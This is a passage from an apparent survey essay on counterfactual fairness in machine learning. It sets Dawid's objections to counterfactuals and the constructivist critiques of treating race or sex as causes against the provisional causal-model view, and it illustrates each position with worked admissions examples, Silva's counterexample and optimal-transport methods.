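One such patient might toss a coin at each of 200 headaches to decide whether to take aspirin, and recover in 60 of the 100 episodes with aspirin and 40 of the 100 without. She should probably take aspirin next time, but she cannot tell whether a particular headache that went away after aspirin would have gone away anyway. If aspirin never prevents recovery, it made the difference in about a third of her 60 recoveries. If her headaches go away after aspirin only when they would otherwise have persisted, it made the difference in all 60. Her headaches raise the same difficulty as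 the college's applicants, because unobserved conditions vary from one headache to the next.

Pearl's answer to the charge of fatalism makes this problem harder to avoid. He agrees that it seems "horridly fatalistic" to say that a person's identity determines both responses, so he proposes that the error term cover everything, biological or psychological, that might affect the reaction before or after the treatment. This is more believable, but the more the error term covers, the less likely it is to have the same value at the next headache. The repeated trial then supports a prediction about next time, which Dawid can also make from this patient's own $P_0$ and $P_1$.

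If an attribute is lifelong, the trial can't include even one round under the other condition. The applicant can retake the college's test every year, but each attempt shows only how she does as a member of group 1. If something changed her group at eighteen, her earlier schooling would still affect her result, so a new test would measure the effect of joining group 0 at eighteen.

The alternative is to use another person as a stand-in for the applicant. If the groups are the sexes, a brother who passed might show how the applicant would have done as a man, but only if the two share everything else that affects the result. Pearl points out that some such assumptions have testable implications. One is monotonicity, the assumption that changing $A$ in a given direction never makes anyone's outcome worse, which would fix the applicant's probability at 1/3 if there is no confounding. Data can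 refute this assumption but cannot confirm it.

### The counterfactuals Dawid accepts

Dawid separates questions about the effects of causes ("Will aspirin help my headache?") from questions about the causes of effects ("Did aspirin cure it?"). His decision theory deals with the first kind. For the second, which arises when courts assign responsibility or blame, he thinks some form of counterfactual logic appears unavoidable. The applicant's question is of the second kind, since she has already been rejected and wants to know whether her group caused the rejection.

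In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid complains that even philosophers rarely distinguish counterfactuals from hypotheticals, which are forecasts of what will happen if someone takes a certain action. He concedes that he has not managed to escape counterfactuals, which he says "annoys me".

Accepting the question does not make its answer precise. In Dawid's model, the expected effect on someone whose outcome under treatment 1 was $y$ is

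$$y - \theta_0 - \rho(y - \theta_1).$$

Suppose test scores average 70 in group 0 and 60 in group 1, and a member of group 1 scores 50. Her expected loss from being in group 1 is $20 - 10\rho$ points, which is between 10 and 20 points if $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. Dawid suggests looking for further information about people that narrows this range. He thinks an unambiguous answer will generally require an essentially deterministic theory.

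Dawid also keeps a version of the average effect on people who actually received a treatment, which he reinterprets as advice to a person who would normally receive the treatment but still has a choice. For the college, with group 1 as the treatment, this effect is the 20-point loss to actual members of group 1, which a survey and an ideal experiment together can establish. Dawid says nobody can estimate the same average for people with a particular outcome under the treatment, such as members of group 1 who failed. His reinterpretation fits the college better than the applicant, because the college has to choose a rule for next year's applicants, while she cannot choose her group.

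The dispute is still active. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) calls a recent proposal by Pearl and others for choosing individual patients' treatments "dangerously misguided". Defenders of counterfactuals object that banning them would also rule out questions about causes of effects and much of the analysis of direct and indirect effects. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) seeks a middle position by dropping the assumptions in Pearl's account that he considers unwarranted. His version assigns probabilities to counterfactuals directly in probabilistic causal models, so one can reject hidden determinism and still use counterfactuals.

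### Interventional and group-level replacements

Someone who accepts Dawid's standard can replace counterfactual fairness with a requirement that experiments could settle. An interventional measure compares the acceptance rate if everyone were in group 0 with the rate if everyone were in group 1:

$$P(\hat{Y}_0 = 1) = P(\hat{Y}_1 = 1).$$

The college fails under both the aligned and the reversed model, with acceptance rates of 60% and 40%. A stricter intervention also sets the features to a chosen value, to check whether the acceptance rate still depends on group. The college passes this measure. The choice between the two measures depends on whether the effect of group on test results counts as unfair.

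The first measure could support a complaint on behalf of group 1 as a whole, which has 200 fewer acceptances than it would have had if its members had been in group 0. The measure doesn't show who lost a place, or even how many people did, because the aligned and reversed models differ on both.

Plečko and Bareinboim's more detailed replacement divides the observed gap between the groups into three parts. The direct effect comes from how the decision-maker treats group membership itself. The indirect effect runs through features such as the test result. The spurious effect comes from other causes associated with group membership, such as the district where people live.

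Suppose that better schools in one district explain part of the gap in pass rates, so that only 50% of the people in group 1 would have passed in group 0. Suppose also that the college now accepts, at random, one in ten of the members of group 0 who fail. It accepts 64% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, a gap of 24 points:

| Part of the gap | Comparison | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Group 1 with its own test results but group 0's admission rule (46%), against group 1 as it is (40%) | 6 |
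| Indirect | Group 1 if its members had been in group 0 throughout (55%), against the 46% above | 9 |
| Spurious | Actual group 0 (64%), against the 55% above | 9 |

The college could remove the direct part by ending its concession to group 0. Removing the indirect part would require changing the test or how applicants prepare for it. The spurious part reflects a difference between districts. This breakdown is much more informative than the 24-point gap alone, and it doesn't depend on how each person's two test results are paired.

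The 46% figure does combine a decision from one world with test results from another. *A First Course in Causal Inference* discusses whether such nested outcomes are science or metaphysics. Analysts usually estimate them by assuming that the error terms are independent, which no experiment on the recorded variables can verify. But here the college could produce the figure directly by applying group 0's rule to files from group 1. This would also show that the applicant, with her failed test, would have had a one-in-ten chance under the other group's rule, but not whether she would have failed the test in group 0, because the indirect effect is only an average for her group.

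### Whether counterfactual fairness is just demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2023) make the bolder claim that counterfactual fairness is "basically" demographic parity, which requires equal decision rates for both groups. If so, anyone with the college's records could check for counterfactual fairness by counting the decisions in each group. Silva wrote his 2024 note in response.

Half of the claim holds when there is no unmeasured confounding. If a rule is counterfactually fair, members of group 0 with any given record would get the same distribution of decisions in group 1. Averaging over their records gives

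$$P(\hat{Y}_0 = y \mid A = 0) = P(\hat{Y}_1 = y \mid A = 0).$$

Without confounding, the right-hand side equals $P(\hat{Y}_1 = y \mid A = 1)$, the distribution for the actual members of group 1, so the decision rates are equal. The rates can differ if there is confounding. For example, a college that accepted everyone from the district with better schools would be counterfactually fair if group membership had no effect on where people live. But if a larger share of group 0 lived in that district, the college would accept a larger share of group 0.

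Rosenblatt and Witter claim the converse in their Theorem 4, that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness. According to Silva, their proof takes a predictor that satisfies parity, treats it as an estimate of the hidden causes, and builds a supposedly counterfactually fair predictor from that estimate. Silva objects that this mistakes a mathematical construct for a cause. Converting any continuous score into a percentile within the person's group gives percentiles that are evenly spread in both groups, as $U$ is in the college models. But someone at the 30th percentile of group 1 would not necessarily have been at the 30th percentile of group 0.

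His counterexample uses a numerical test score. Let $X_0$ and $X_1$ be jointly normal with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, standard deviations $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$, and correlation $\rho$, and assume no confounding. The college standardises each score within the applicant's group:

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{X - \mu_A}{\sigma_A}.$$

In both groups, $\hat{Y}$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, so any cut-off accepts the same share of each. This is true for every value of $\rho$, because each group's records involve only one of the two potential outcomes.

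To check counterfactual fairness, set both means to 0 and both variances to 1, so that $\hat{Y} = X$. One can then write

$$X_1 = \rho X_0 + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\;\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal variable independent of $X_0$. This gives $X_1$ a variance of $\rho^2 + (1 - \rho^2) = 1$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with $X_0$, as required. For a member of group 0 with score $x$, $\hat{Y}_0$ is exactly $x$, while

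$$\hat{Y}_1 \mid X = x,\ A = 0 \;\sim\; N(\rho x,\ 1 - \rho^2).$$

Counterfactual fairness requires these two distributions to match for every $x$. The second must therefore have zero variance, which leaves $\rho = 1$ or $\rho = -1$. If $\rho = -1$, the score in group 1 would be $-x$, which equals $x$ only at zero. The standardised score is therefore counterfactually fair only if $\rho = 1$. (Silva's text gives the means as 1, but his formula $\rho x$ is correct for means of 0. With means of 1 it would be $1 + \rho(x - 1)$, and the conclusion would be the same.)

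If the college accepts scores above 0, it rejects someone who scores $-0.5$. With $\rho = 1$, she would also have been rejected in the other group. With $\rho = 0.8$, her score there would be centred on $-0.4$ with a standard deviation of 0.6, which gives her about a 25% chance of acceptance. With $\rho = 0$, her chance would be 50%. The college's records would look the same in all three cases.

The condition $\rho = 1$ amounts to rank preservation, which a shared error term implies. Under $X = A + \varepsilon$, a predictor based on $X - A$ satisfies parity and is also counterfactually fair, because it depends only on $\varepsilon$. Silva points out that this guarantee depends on the causal assumption and disappears if each group has its own error term.

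A weaker version of Rosenblatt and Witter's claim is true. For a fixed rule and no confounding, the rule is counterfactually fair under at least one model that fits the data if and only if the two groups' decision rates are equal. Such a model pairs each person's two results so that both lead to the same decision. Even a college that accepted the top half of group 0 and the bottom half of group 1 would have a counterfactually fair rule if $\rho$ were $-1$. An auditor who has ruled out confounding can therefore reject counterfactual fairness when the rates differ, but can conclude only that the rule might be counterfactually fair when they are equal.

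## The view that changing a person's race or sex is not a well-defined supposition

Dawid objects that nobody could check how the rejected applicant would have done in group 0. Some philosophers and legal scholars go further and argue that, if the groups are races or sexes, the words "had she been in group 0" may not describe any definite change to her. In that case $X_0$ would have no true value, not even a hidden one, and neither the aligned model nor the reversed model could be right about it.

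### The argument

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) compares the claim that a window would not have shattered if Suzy had not thrown a rock with the claim that a college would have admitted Nora if she had not been Latina. It is easy to imagine Suzy not throwing the rock while everything else stays the same. But to imagine Nora not being Latina, someone has to decide whether to change her ancestry, her appearance, her neighbourhood, how her teachers treated her, or all of these.

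The argument has three steps:

1. A counterfactual is true or false only if it supposes a definite change, which includes settling what stays the same.
2. Race and sex consist partly of social facts, such as where people live, how they are schooled and how others treat them. Causal models list these same facts as effects of race or sex.
3. A change that leaves those facts alone does not fully change the person's race or sex, while a change that alters all of them does not leave the same person to compare.

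Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, defend the second step by separating causes from constituents. A rock that breaks a window exists before the break and independently of it, whereas hydrogen and oxygen atoms don't cause a water molecule, because they are what it consists of. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that Sunday Mass is likewise a constituent of Catholicism, not an effect of it. A causal diagram with an arrow from "Catholic" to "Sunday Mass" implies that if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, Catholicism would otherwise stay the same and keep its other effects. This follows from modularity, the assumption that one can alter one causal link in a model without disturbing the rest.

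They argue that sex resembles Catholicism in this respect. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but earlobes have no social meaning. Sex discrimination is a more serious wrong because people expect different careers of men and women, steer them towards different subjects and treat them differently. An analyst who removes those patterns from a model to isolate the effect of sex also removes much of what sex is.

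This argument is more convincing about whole categories than about individuals. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can easily imagine a Catholic who never attends Mass, since one lapsed Catholic doesn't change what Catholicism is. Likewise, moving one applicant to the other group would not change what the groups are. Counterfactual fairness in its basic form also changes everything downstream of $A$ together, so it has less need to separate sex from its consequences than a measure of direct effects does. But it still needs something about the applicant to stay the same. In a causal model this is the error term, and the critics doubt that a real person has anything that would stay the same in this way.

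### Holland's slogan and the same-person problem

Holland and the statistician Donald Rubin summed up an older version of the objection as "no causation without manipulation". Holland (1986) required that each unit could have received either the cause or its alternative. He thought attributes such as race failed this test, because a unit whose attribute changed would no longer be the same unit. In *Causation and Race*, Holland (2003) still denies that race is a causal variable, but gives it a role in studies of other causes because their effects can differ by race. For example, a preparation course might raise the pass rate by 15 points in group 1 and by 5 points in group 0. A college could learn this by assigning the course at random, without supposing that anyone's race had been different.

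A common reply is that practical limits on manipulation don't matter, since the Moon causes tides even though nobody can move it. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, accepts this reply and still rejects the supposition. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy, made up as a white man, gets a free newspaper and a $50,000 loan without collateral. The make-up temporarily changed how people saw him. Supposing that he were white is different from supposing that people saw him as white, because his education, speech and humour all came from living as a black man in the United States.

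Kohler-Hausmann compares this with asking how Hillary Clinton's inauguration in January 2017 would have affected metro ridership in Washington. Clinton could have been inaugurated only if earlier events, such as the voting, had gone differently. Philosophers call such counterfactuals "backtracking" because they change the past as well as the present. Holland's test is whether anyone could apply the change to the same unit, but Kohler-Hausmann argues that we don't even have a coherent description of the changed unit.

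### Where the critics differ

Kohler-Hausmann draws the most radical conclusion, that discrimination is not a causal effect of race. She treats discrimination as a "thick" ethical concept, which both describes and evaluates an action, as "cruel" does. In her view, identifying discrimination requires an account of what race is and a moral theory of how people should be treated given what it is. She and Hu still see a role for formal models, but they propose diagrams of the practices that constitute a group. Such a diagram could help someone ask how the social meaning of being a woman would change if as many women as men applied to mathematics departments. This counterfactual is about society, so a rejected applicant would learn nothing from it about her own case.

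Kasirzadeh and Smart more cautiously conclude that social categories "most often" may not allow the required manipulation. They list questions for anyone who wants to use such counterfactuals anyway, beginning with which theory of race the user accepts and why. They consider three theories. Sceptics think there are no races to change, and constructivists think race is a product of history and power. Perhaps only the third theory, that race is a biological attribute, fits counterfactual fairness, and Kasirzadeh and Smart consider that theory scientifically outdated.

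This elimination is premature. Kasirzadeh and Smart describe counterfactual fairness as changing a person's race while everything else about the person stays the same, but the definition requires recalculating whatever depends on race. A constructivist can suppose that Nora grew up with a different racial status and that her schooling differed accordingly. This correction doesn't answer Kasirzadeh and Smart's other argument, which is that there are many such lives, people disagree about which is most similar to Nora's actual one, and her admission may depend on which one is chosen.

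### Two ways to suppose that she had been a man

Suppose a woman applies to an engineering programme that adds a test score, $T$, to an interview mark, $V$, and accepts anyone with a total of at least 70. She took the test before applying. Let $A$ be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let

$$T = U_T - 8A, \qquad V = U_V - 3A.$$

Women lose eight points on the test because their schools steered them away from advanced mathematics, and three points in the interview because the interviewer marks women down. She scored 52 and 12, so her error terms are 60 and 15. The result if she had been a man depends on when the change takes place:

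| Man from | Test score | Interview mark | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (actual case) | 52 | 12 | 64 | reject |
| The day of application | 52 | 15 | 67 | reject |
| Conception | 60 | 15 | 75 | accept |

Her rejection satisfies counterfactual fairness if $A$ means sex from the day of application, because her test score was already fixed by then, but violates it if $A$ means sex from conception, because $A$ then affects the score. Both calculations use the same equations and error terms, so the disagreement does not come from cross-world dependence. $A$ could also mean sex from a date in between. If girls lose half of the eight points before the age of eleven, a change at eleven would raise her total to 71, which is enough for a place.

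Neither date gives a perfectly clear supposition. If the change is made at conception, a male embryo would have come from a different sperm, so the boy in the last row is genetically more like her brother. If it is made on the day of application, her file may name a girls' school. Leaving the file as it is would present the interviewer with a man whose history is puzzling, and naming a boys' school instead would require changing events before that day.

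Still, the example shows only that the supposition is ambiguous, not that it is meaningless. Once someone fixes the date and the equations, the answer can be calculated. But no evidence could verify which date is correct, because the choice depends largely on the moral question of whether the programme ought to make up for unequal schooling.

The ambiguity remains even if everyone agrees that schooling should count. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML*, a statistics blog post by Jessica, quotes an example from Lily Hu about Jamal, a Black student with a 3.7 grade average at a school she calls predominantly Black. Hu asks which white student is his counterpart. One candidate has the same 3.7 at the same school. Another has a 3.9 at that school, which adjusts for the average gap between Black and white students there. A third has a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby, which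 adjusts for the national gap. If an employer called back only students with at least a 3.85, Jamal's treatment would look unfair compared with the 3.9 student's but fair compared with that of the other two.

### Whether complexity makes race causally idle

Silva rejects the argument that, because race has many aspects and no obvious intervention controls all of them, no meaningful aspect of race can be a cause. He calls this argument an "old favorite zombie", and he is right that the conclusion doesn't follow. Similarly, people can lose ten kilograms through exercise, surgery or illness, with different effects on their health, but this doesn't mean that body weight has no effects.

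Silva also repeats a jibe by the statistician Cosma Shalizi that many statisticians who deny that race and sex are causes have worked for the Educational Testing Service. That organisation has an interest in denying that race or sex affects anyone's score on the SAT, the American college entrance test. It published Holland's 2003 report, but this has no bearing on whether his argument is sound.

Silva's reply answers anyone who infers from complexity that race makes no difference, but Kohler-Hausmann does not infer this. She describes race as fundamental to people's life chances in the United States, and she objects that it has shaped so much of a person that we cannot say what would be left after changing it. Silva's reply leaves open that a claim about the applicant could be meaningful, but someone still has to specify the change.

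### Race as a composite variable

Sen and Wasow's *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (2016) tries to make the supposition well defined by dividing race into elements. Some of these, such as name, dialect and neighbourhood, can change while a person's race in the ordinary sense does not. The rejected applicant could ask whether she would have passed if her family had lived in another district. This is a definite supposition about her, and her family could have moved.

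Asking whether the applicant's school district made a difference is not the same as asking whether her race did. The district might have made no difference even though her teachers' low expectations did. Examining each element of race separately may not answer the question about race, because the elements' effects can depend on one another. Kohler-Hausmann objects that the metaphor of a bundle assumes that each stick keeps its causal properties when the others change. Living in a wealthy neighbourhood, for instance, may not bring a Black family everything it brings a white one. The question about the district is better defined, but it is no easier to verify for one person, since nobody can observe the applicant's results in both districts.

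James Woodward, a philosopher known for analysing causes in terms of interventions, has come to a similar position. In *Race as a Cause* (2026), he argues that claims such as "race causes low income" often commit us to counterfactuals that we don't know how to assess. He would replace them with studies of the specific economic and social mechanisms that produce racial disadvantage. He agrees with some of the constitutive critics' objections but defends causal analysis as central to addressing racial inequality. On his approach, several narrower questions about the applicant's schooling and the test would replace her single question.

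### Perceived race

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, take the decision-maker rather than the applicant as the unit, and define the treatment as the decision-maker's perception of the applicant's race or sex, which can change even if the attribute itself can't. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, suggests that the treatment starts when the decision-maker first perceives the trait, so an analyst can hold fixed, as background, everything that happened to the applicant before then.

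The approach needs an identifiable decision-maker. *Causation and Manipulation, V*, a post on a Harvard blog, gives a jury in a death penalty case and a firm facing a discrimination lawsuit as suitable examples. "The public" and "all employers in the United States" are unsuitable because one can't say when the treatment happens, and because the counterfactuals are too hard to imagine.

In the engineering case, changing the interviewer's perception gives the second row of the table, where the woman gains three marks and still misses the cut-off. This claim about her application covers how the interviewer reacted to her but leaves out how her schooling affected her test score. As Kohler-Hausmann notes, Greiner and Rubin admit that much depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events".

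It is also unclear what perceiving someone's race includes. Kusner and colleagues cited race perception as something an experimenter could change, but Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people don't agree on what they perceive as race. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) develops the point with the example of a prosecutor who reads an arrestee's file and decides whether to bring charges. Suppose that seeing the arrestee as Black leads the prosecutor to assume that he is poor. If that assumption is part of perceiving his race, a study that holds perceived poverty fixed removes part of the effect it is meant to measure, but if the assumption is separate, a study that lets perceived poverty vary mixes its effect with that of perceived race.

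*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, a philosophy preprint, discusses the signals of race instead. A researcher can control a signal, such as the name on a form, more directly than how a reader interprets it. But the researcher must still decide which other details in the file should change with the name. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this decision requires a view about which differences between applicants a fair decision-maker may consider.

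## The view that the judgement is testable as part of a provisional causal model

Anyone who supposes that an applicant had belonged to another group has to decide what else about the applicant would have been different. Kusner and colleagues would write that decision as equations, so that others can check what the equations imply about data. They would keep the assumptions that nobody can check as conjectures until evidence turns up against them. They treat "had her race been different" as shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once.

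This position accepts much of what Dawid says about evidence. Silva shares his distaste for unnecessary counterfactuals and thinks his critique is worth keeping in mind. But Kusner and colleagues argue that using group averages instead doesn't avoid untestable claims. Someone who defends a rule with equal average acceptance rates by saying that the averages hide no offsetting gains and losses is making what they call "a counterfactual claim in disguise".

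Loftus and colleagues hold that a model is open to correction if its hidden variables have a clear meaning in the field, such as a student's knowledge, because a later study can then measure them. Suppose the college's error term $U$ stands for preparation, and the aligned model implies that better-prepared applicants do better in both groups. If researchers later measure preparation and find that the best-prepared members of group 1 fail most often, the college has to give up the model. Researchers could not run this test if $U$ had no specific meaning, because they would not know what to measure.

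### Three levels of modelling

Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of modelling, each with stronger assumptions than the last. They apply them to their survey of American law students, which records race ($r$), sex ($s$), earlier grades (GPA), entrance scores (LSAT) and first-year grades (FYA).

Level 1 uses only recorded features that race and sex do not affect. It requires a view about the causal order of the variables, but no equations. No recorded feature in the law school data meets this condition.

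Level 2 adds a hidden variable, here a student's knowledge $K$, which influences the recorded features but doesn't fully determine them:

$$\text{GPA} \sim N(g_{rs} + c_1 K,\ \sigma)$$
$$\text{LSAT} \sim \text{Poisson}\big(e^{h_{rs} + c_2 K}\big)$$
$$\text{FYA} \sim N(m_{rs} + c_3 K,\ 1), \qquad K \sim N(0, 1)$$

The terms $g_{rs}$, $h_{rs}$ and $m_{rs}$ are baselines for students of race $r$ and sex $s$, each the sum of an effect of race and an effect of sex. The weights $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ measure how strongly knowledge, $K$, affects each outcome. A student whose grades and scores are high for someone of her race and sex gets a high estimate of $K$, and the predictor uses only that estimate.

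Level 3 makes the model deterministic. Each feature is an average for the student's race and sex plus an error term, for example

$$\text{GPA} = g_{rs} + \epsilon_G.$$

Subtracting the average from the actual grade gives the error term exactly. If the averages are 3.0 in one group and 3.3 in another, a student in the first group with a 3.2 has an error term of 0.2 and would certainly have had a 3.5 in the second. The predictor uses these error terms instead of the grades and scores.

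Level 3 predicted grades slightly better than Level 2, but not as well as a model that merely left out race and sex. Its advantage over Level 2 isn't evidence for its assumptions about counterfactuals, because prediction error compares predictions with the grades students actually got, not with the grades they would have got as members of another race.

Other features of the data from a large survey could refute the Level 2 model's equations as written. In these equations, race and sex shift average grades but don't change how strongly knowledge affects them, so the covariance between earlier and first-year grades must be $c_1 c_3$ in every combination of race and sex. The variance of entrance scores within a combination also can't be smaller than their mean, because a Poisson variable's variance equals its mean, and differences in knowledge only add to the variance.

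But suppose we replace $K$ with $-K$ for members of one race in all three equations. Since $K$ follows a bell curve centred on zero, the model still predicts exactly the same data, but it now implies that the strongest students of that race would have been among the weakest had they belonged to another. Only a measurement of knowledge, or of something closely related to it, could provide evidence against this version.

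### What could refute each assumption

A model such as $X = U - 10A$, in which belonging to group 1 lowers a test score by ten points, combines several assumptions, some of which are more testable than others.

The first concerns missing arrows. If a causal diagram has no arrow from group to district, that means group has no direct effect on where people live. If no other cause links the two, equal shares of each group should live in the district, so a finding of 70% and 40% would contradict the diagram. A defender could reply that an unrecorded common cause, such as grandparents' wealth, produced the difference, and settling the matter might take an experiment. Equal shares wouldn't prove the diagram right either, since two influences can cancel out.

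Analysts also usually assume that the error terms are independent and, in particular, that $U$ has the same distribution in both groups. An ideal experiment would refute this assumption if its pass rates differed from the survey's. Nobody can run such an experiment on race or sex, but facts about how people came to be in a dataset can sometimes refute it instead.

The assumption of additive noise is easier to refute. If the only effect of group is to subtract ten points, the score distributions in the two groups must have the same spread and shape. A standard deviation of 12 in group 0 and 8 in group 1 would rule this out. The analyst could repair the model by letting group rescale the error term as well as shift the score.

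Such a repair would still assume that each person has a single error term shared across worlds. Silva calls the difference between a shared error term and a separate one for each group "undetectable by experiment". Records of groups and scores can never rule out a shared error term, because one can always define $U$ as a person's percentile and read the score off the distribution for either group.

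Monotonicity has testable consequences. If moving from group 1 to group 0 never lowers anyone's score, and there is no confounding, then the share of people scoring above any cut-off must be at least as large in group 0 as in group 1. The same must be true among people who share a trait that group membership doesn't influence. Suppose 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 pass overall, but the rates among left-handed applicants are 45% and 55%. Moving to group 0 would then turn some left-handed applicants' passes into fails, so monotonicity is false even though the overall rates are consistent with it.

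Data on traits can also refute rank preservation, the assumption that everyone would hold the same rank in either group. If the assumption holds, left-handed people must be spread over the ranks in the same way in both groups. If they average the 70th percentile in group 0 and the 45th in group 1, some people's ranks must depend on their group. Equal averages would not confirm rank preservation, because left-handed people could still swap ranks with one another if their group changed.

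Every newly recorded trait allows a finer test, but these tests cannot determine how potential outcomes are paired among people who are alike in every recorded trait. This matters less the better the traits predict scores. If people with the same traits differ by only a point or two within each group, a person's missing score can vary only a little, but if they differ by forty points, most of the uncertainty remains.

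### Selection into the data

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that the usual models fail because they assume that the error terms are independent of the protected attribute, an assumption that many papers hardly discuss. Under this assumption, the attribute behaves as if it were assigned at random. In the law school data, this would mean that the male applicants, had they been born female, would have looked just like the actual female applicants. Every one of them would still have gone to college and taken the entrance exam, which is hard to believe of the 1950s, when many women had poor access to higher education.

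The problem can arise even if sex is effectively random at birth. Suppose that preparation is spread evenly between 0 and 1 among all men and all women, but men apply only if theirs is above 0.2 and women only if theirs is above 0.5. A woman at 0.6 is at the 20th percentile of female applicants. A model that assumes independent error terms and preserves ranks would place her at the 20th percentile of male applicants had she been a man, but a man with her preparation would be at the 50th. If the college accepted every male applicant above the 40th percentile, the model would wrongly imply that it would have rejected her had she been a man.

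Fawkes and colleagues derive a check that can expose this error. Let $S = 1$ mean that a person is in the dataset. If a model with independent error terms is right about the counterfactuals, then for women with any record $x$,

$$P(S = 1 \mid X = x,\ \text{woman}) \;\le\; \frac{P(S = 1 \mid \text{woman})}{P(S = 1 \mid \text{man})}.$$

In Adult, a set of American census records widely used in fairness research, women appear at a little under half the rate of men, so the right-hand side is about 0.48. But the dataset includes everyone in the census who meets certain conditions, such as working some hours and earning more than $100. For women who meet these conditions, the left-hand side is 1. So if sex was effectively random in the general population, no model with independent error terms can be right about the Adult counterfactuals for sex. For the law school data the limit is 0.753, but that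 dataset has no such inclusion rule to compare it with. Passing the check would not be good evidence for a model.

The provisional view is meant to allow this kind of refutation, but the refutation leaves the analyst worse off. Once the error terms depend on sex in an unknown way, the data no longer determine even how the group as a whole would have done. Fawkes and colleagues prove that a rule that is fair under the mistaken model is still guaranteed to satisfy demographic parity among the people in the dataset, but they argue that it has no further causal meaning.

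To rescue a counterfactual claim about an applicant's sex, an analyst could restrict it to people who would have applied as either sex, but nobody can tell who they are. The analyst could instead suppose that sex changes at the moment of application, in which case grades and entrance scores are already fixed and the model shouldn't alter them. The formal analysis leaves out race because a child's race is associated from birth with family education, wealth and neighbourhood, which makes it implausible to treat race as if it were assigned by a coin toss.

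Silva calls the paper excellent and agrees that selection is extremely important. In 2018 Loftus and colleagues had already described how police stops can make drug use and race look related among the people stopped when they are unrelated in the population. But Silva disputes the claim that counterfactual fairness requires every cause of a protected attribute to be protected too. The 2017 paper allows a rule to use an unprotected cause, and he regards the choice of what to protect as a value judgement.

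Silva's main disagreement with Fawkes and colleagues is over their example of a law school applicant whose disability halves the time available for study. Someone who reaches the application stage anyway is probably exceptional, yet the usual model would treat this person as an average applicant without the disability. Silva replies that a fair predictor can reward each candidate's potential scores both with and without the disability. Suppose a disabled candidate and a non-disabled candidate both score 60, and the disability never raises anyone's score. The disabled candidate might have scored 75 without it, and the other might have scored 50 with it. A predictor that averages each person's two scores gives the disabled candidate 67.5 and the other 55, so it ranks the disabled candidate higher.

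This is a good defence of the definition, but the 75 has to come from a model. If only exceptional disabled people apply, their scores may be distributed like everyone else's. A model fitted to applicants would then estimate that the disability has no effect and predict that the disabled candidate would still have scored 60 without it. The two candidates would tie, the outcome that worried Fawkes and colleagues.

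### Methods that produce a unique counterfactual

Several recent methods assign each person one definite counterfactual, often without a full causal model. Many use optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, compare the distributions to two piles of sand and the method to a plan for moving every grain from one pile to the other. Each member of group 1 gets a counterpart in the distribution for group 0.

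Suppose three members of group 1 score 40, 60 and 80, and three members of group 0 score 50, 70 and 90. Optimal transport can match them by minimising the total squared distance between their scores. Matching them in order gives $100 + 100 + 100 = 300$, while matching them in reverse gives $2500 + 100 + 900 = 3500$. Optimal transport therefore matches 40 with 50, and when there is only one score, people always keep their rank. The data fit the reverse matching equally well. Optimal transport excludes it because it has a larger total, but the records don't show that changing groups would change people's scores as little as possible.

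De Lara and colleagues offer their matches as a practical substitute when nobody knows the causal model. They prove that the matches agree with causal counterfactuals under certain models, including linear ones with additive noise. An advantage of the matches is that every counterfactual is a plausible member of the other group. Changing only "man" to "woman" in a person's record can produce a woman with an unusual height and weight, while transport adjusts these features together.

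Another way to reach a single answer is to use an *invertible* model, in which a person's features and group correspond to exactly one value of the error term, as in $X = U - 10A$. The first of the three steps then recovers $U$ exactly, and the last produces one counterfactual. But a model that reverses the ranks is also invertible, so a further condition is needed to exclude it. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) requires an outcome to keep its rank under different interventions, and treats a mapping that breaks this order as inconsistent. It acknowledges that whether the condition is appropriate depends on the context.

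The same work extends the idea to several features at once, where there is no single ranking to preserve. Suppose mathematics and verbal scores are independent and have identical distributions in both groups. One could match each person with someone who has the same two scores, or with someone who has them swapped. Both matchings reproduce the data. Transport selects the first because it leaves every score unchanged, which is a sensible default rather than an empirical finding about the people.

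In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) instead assume that a known formula recovers a student's underlying ability $V$ exactly from gender and coursework. To construct a counterfactual, they keep $V$, change the gender and draw new coursework at random from that of students with the new gender and the same ability. The random draw represents chance events, such as having a distracting neighbour. Fairness then requires only that male and female students of equal ability have the same distribution of predictions.

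An auditor with the formula for $V$ could check that condition directly from records. Generali Lince and colleagues also prove a limit on the unfairness left by their correction. The limit shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/3}$, so having eight times as many records about halves it. Both the check and the proof take the formula as given. One formula might equate ability with a student's percentile within her gender, and another might reverse the percentiles for women only. Under both, ability would be evenly spread and unrelated to gender, and the guarantee would be equally valid, although the two formulas count different pairs of students as equally able.

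In *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model*, Duong, Li and Xu (2023) try to avoid structural equations by training a neural network to extract a summary of each person that contains no information about the protected attribute. Kusner and colleagues had already objected to an earlier method of this type because independence from the protected attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness. The definition that Duong and colleagues print also conditions its second probability on membership of the other group, so it compares different people with the same record, which is not what the 2017 definition requires.

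### Scoring fairness with the assumed model

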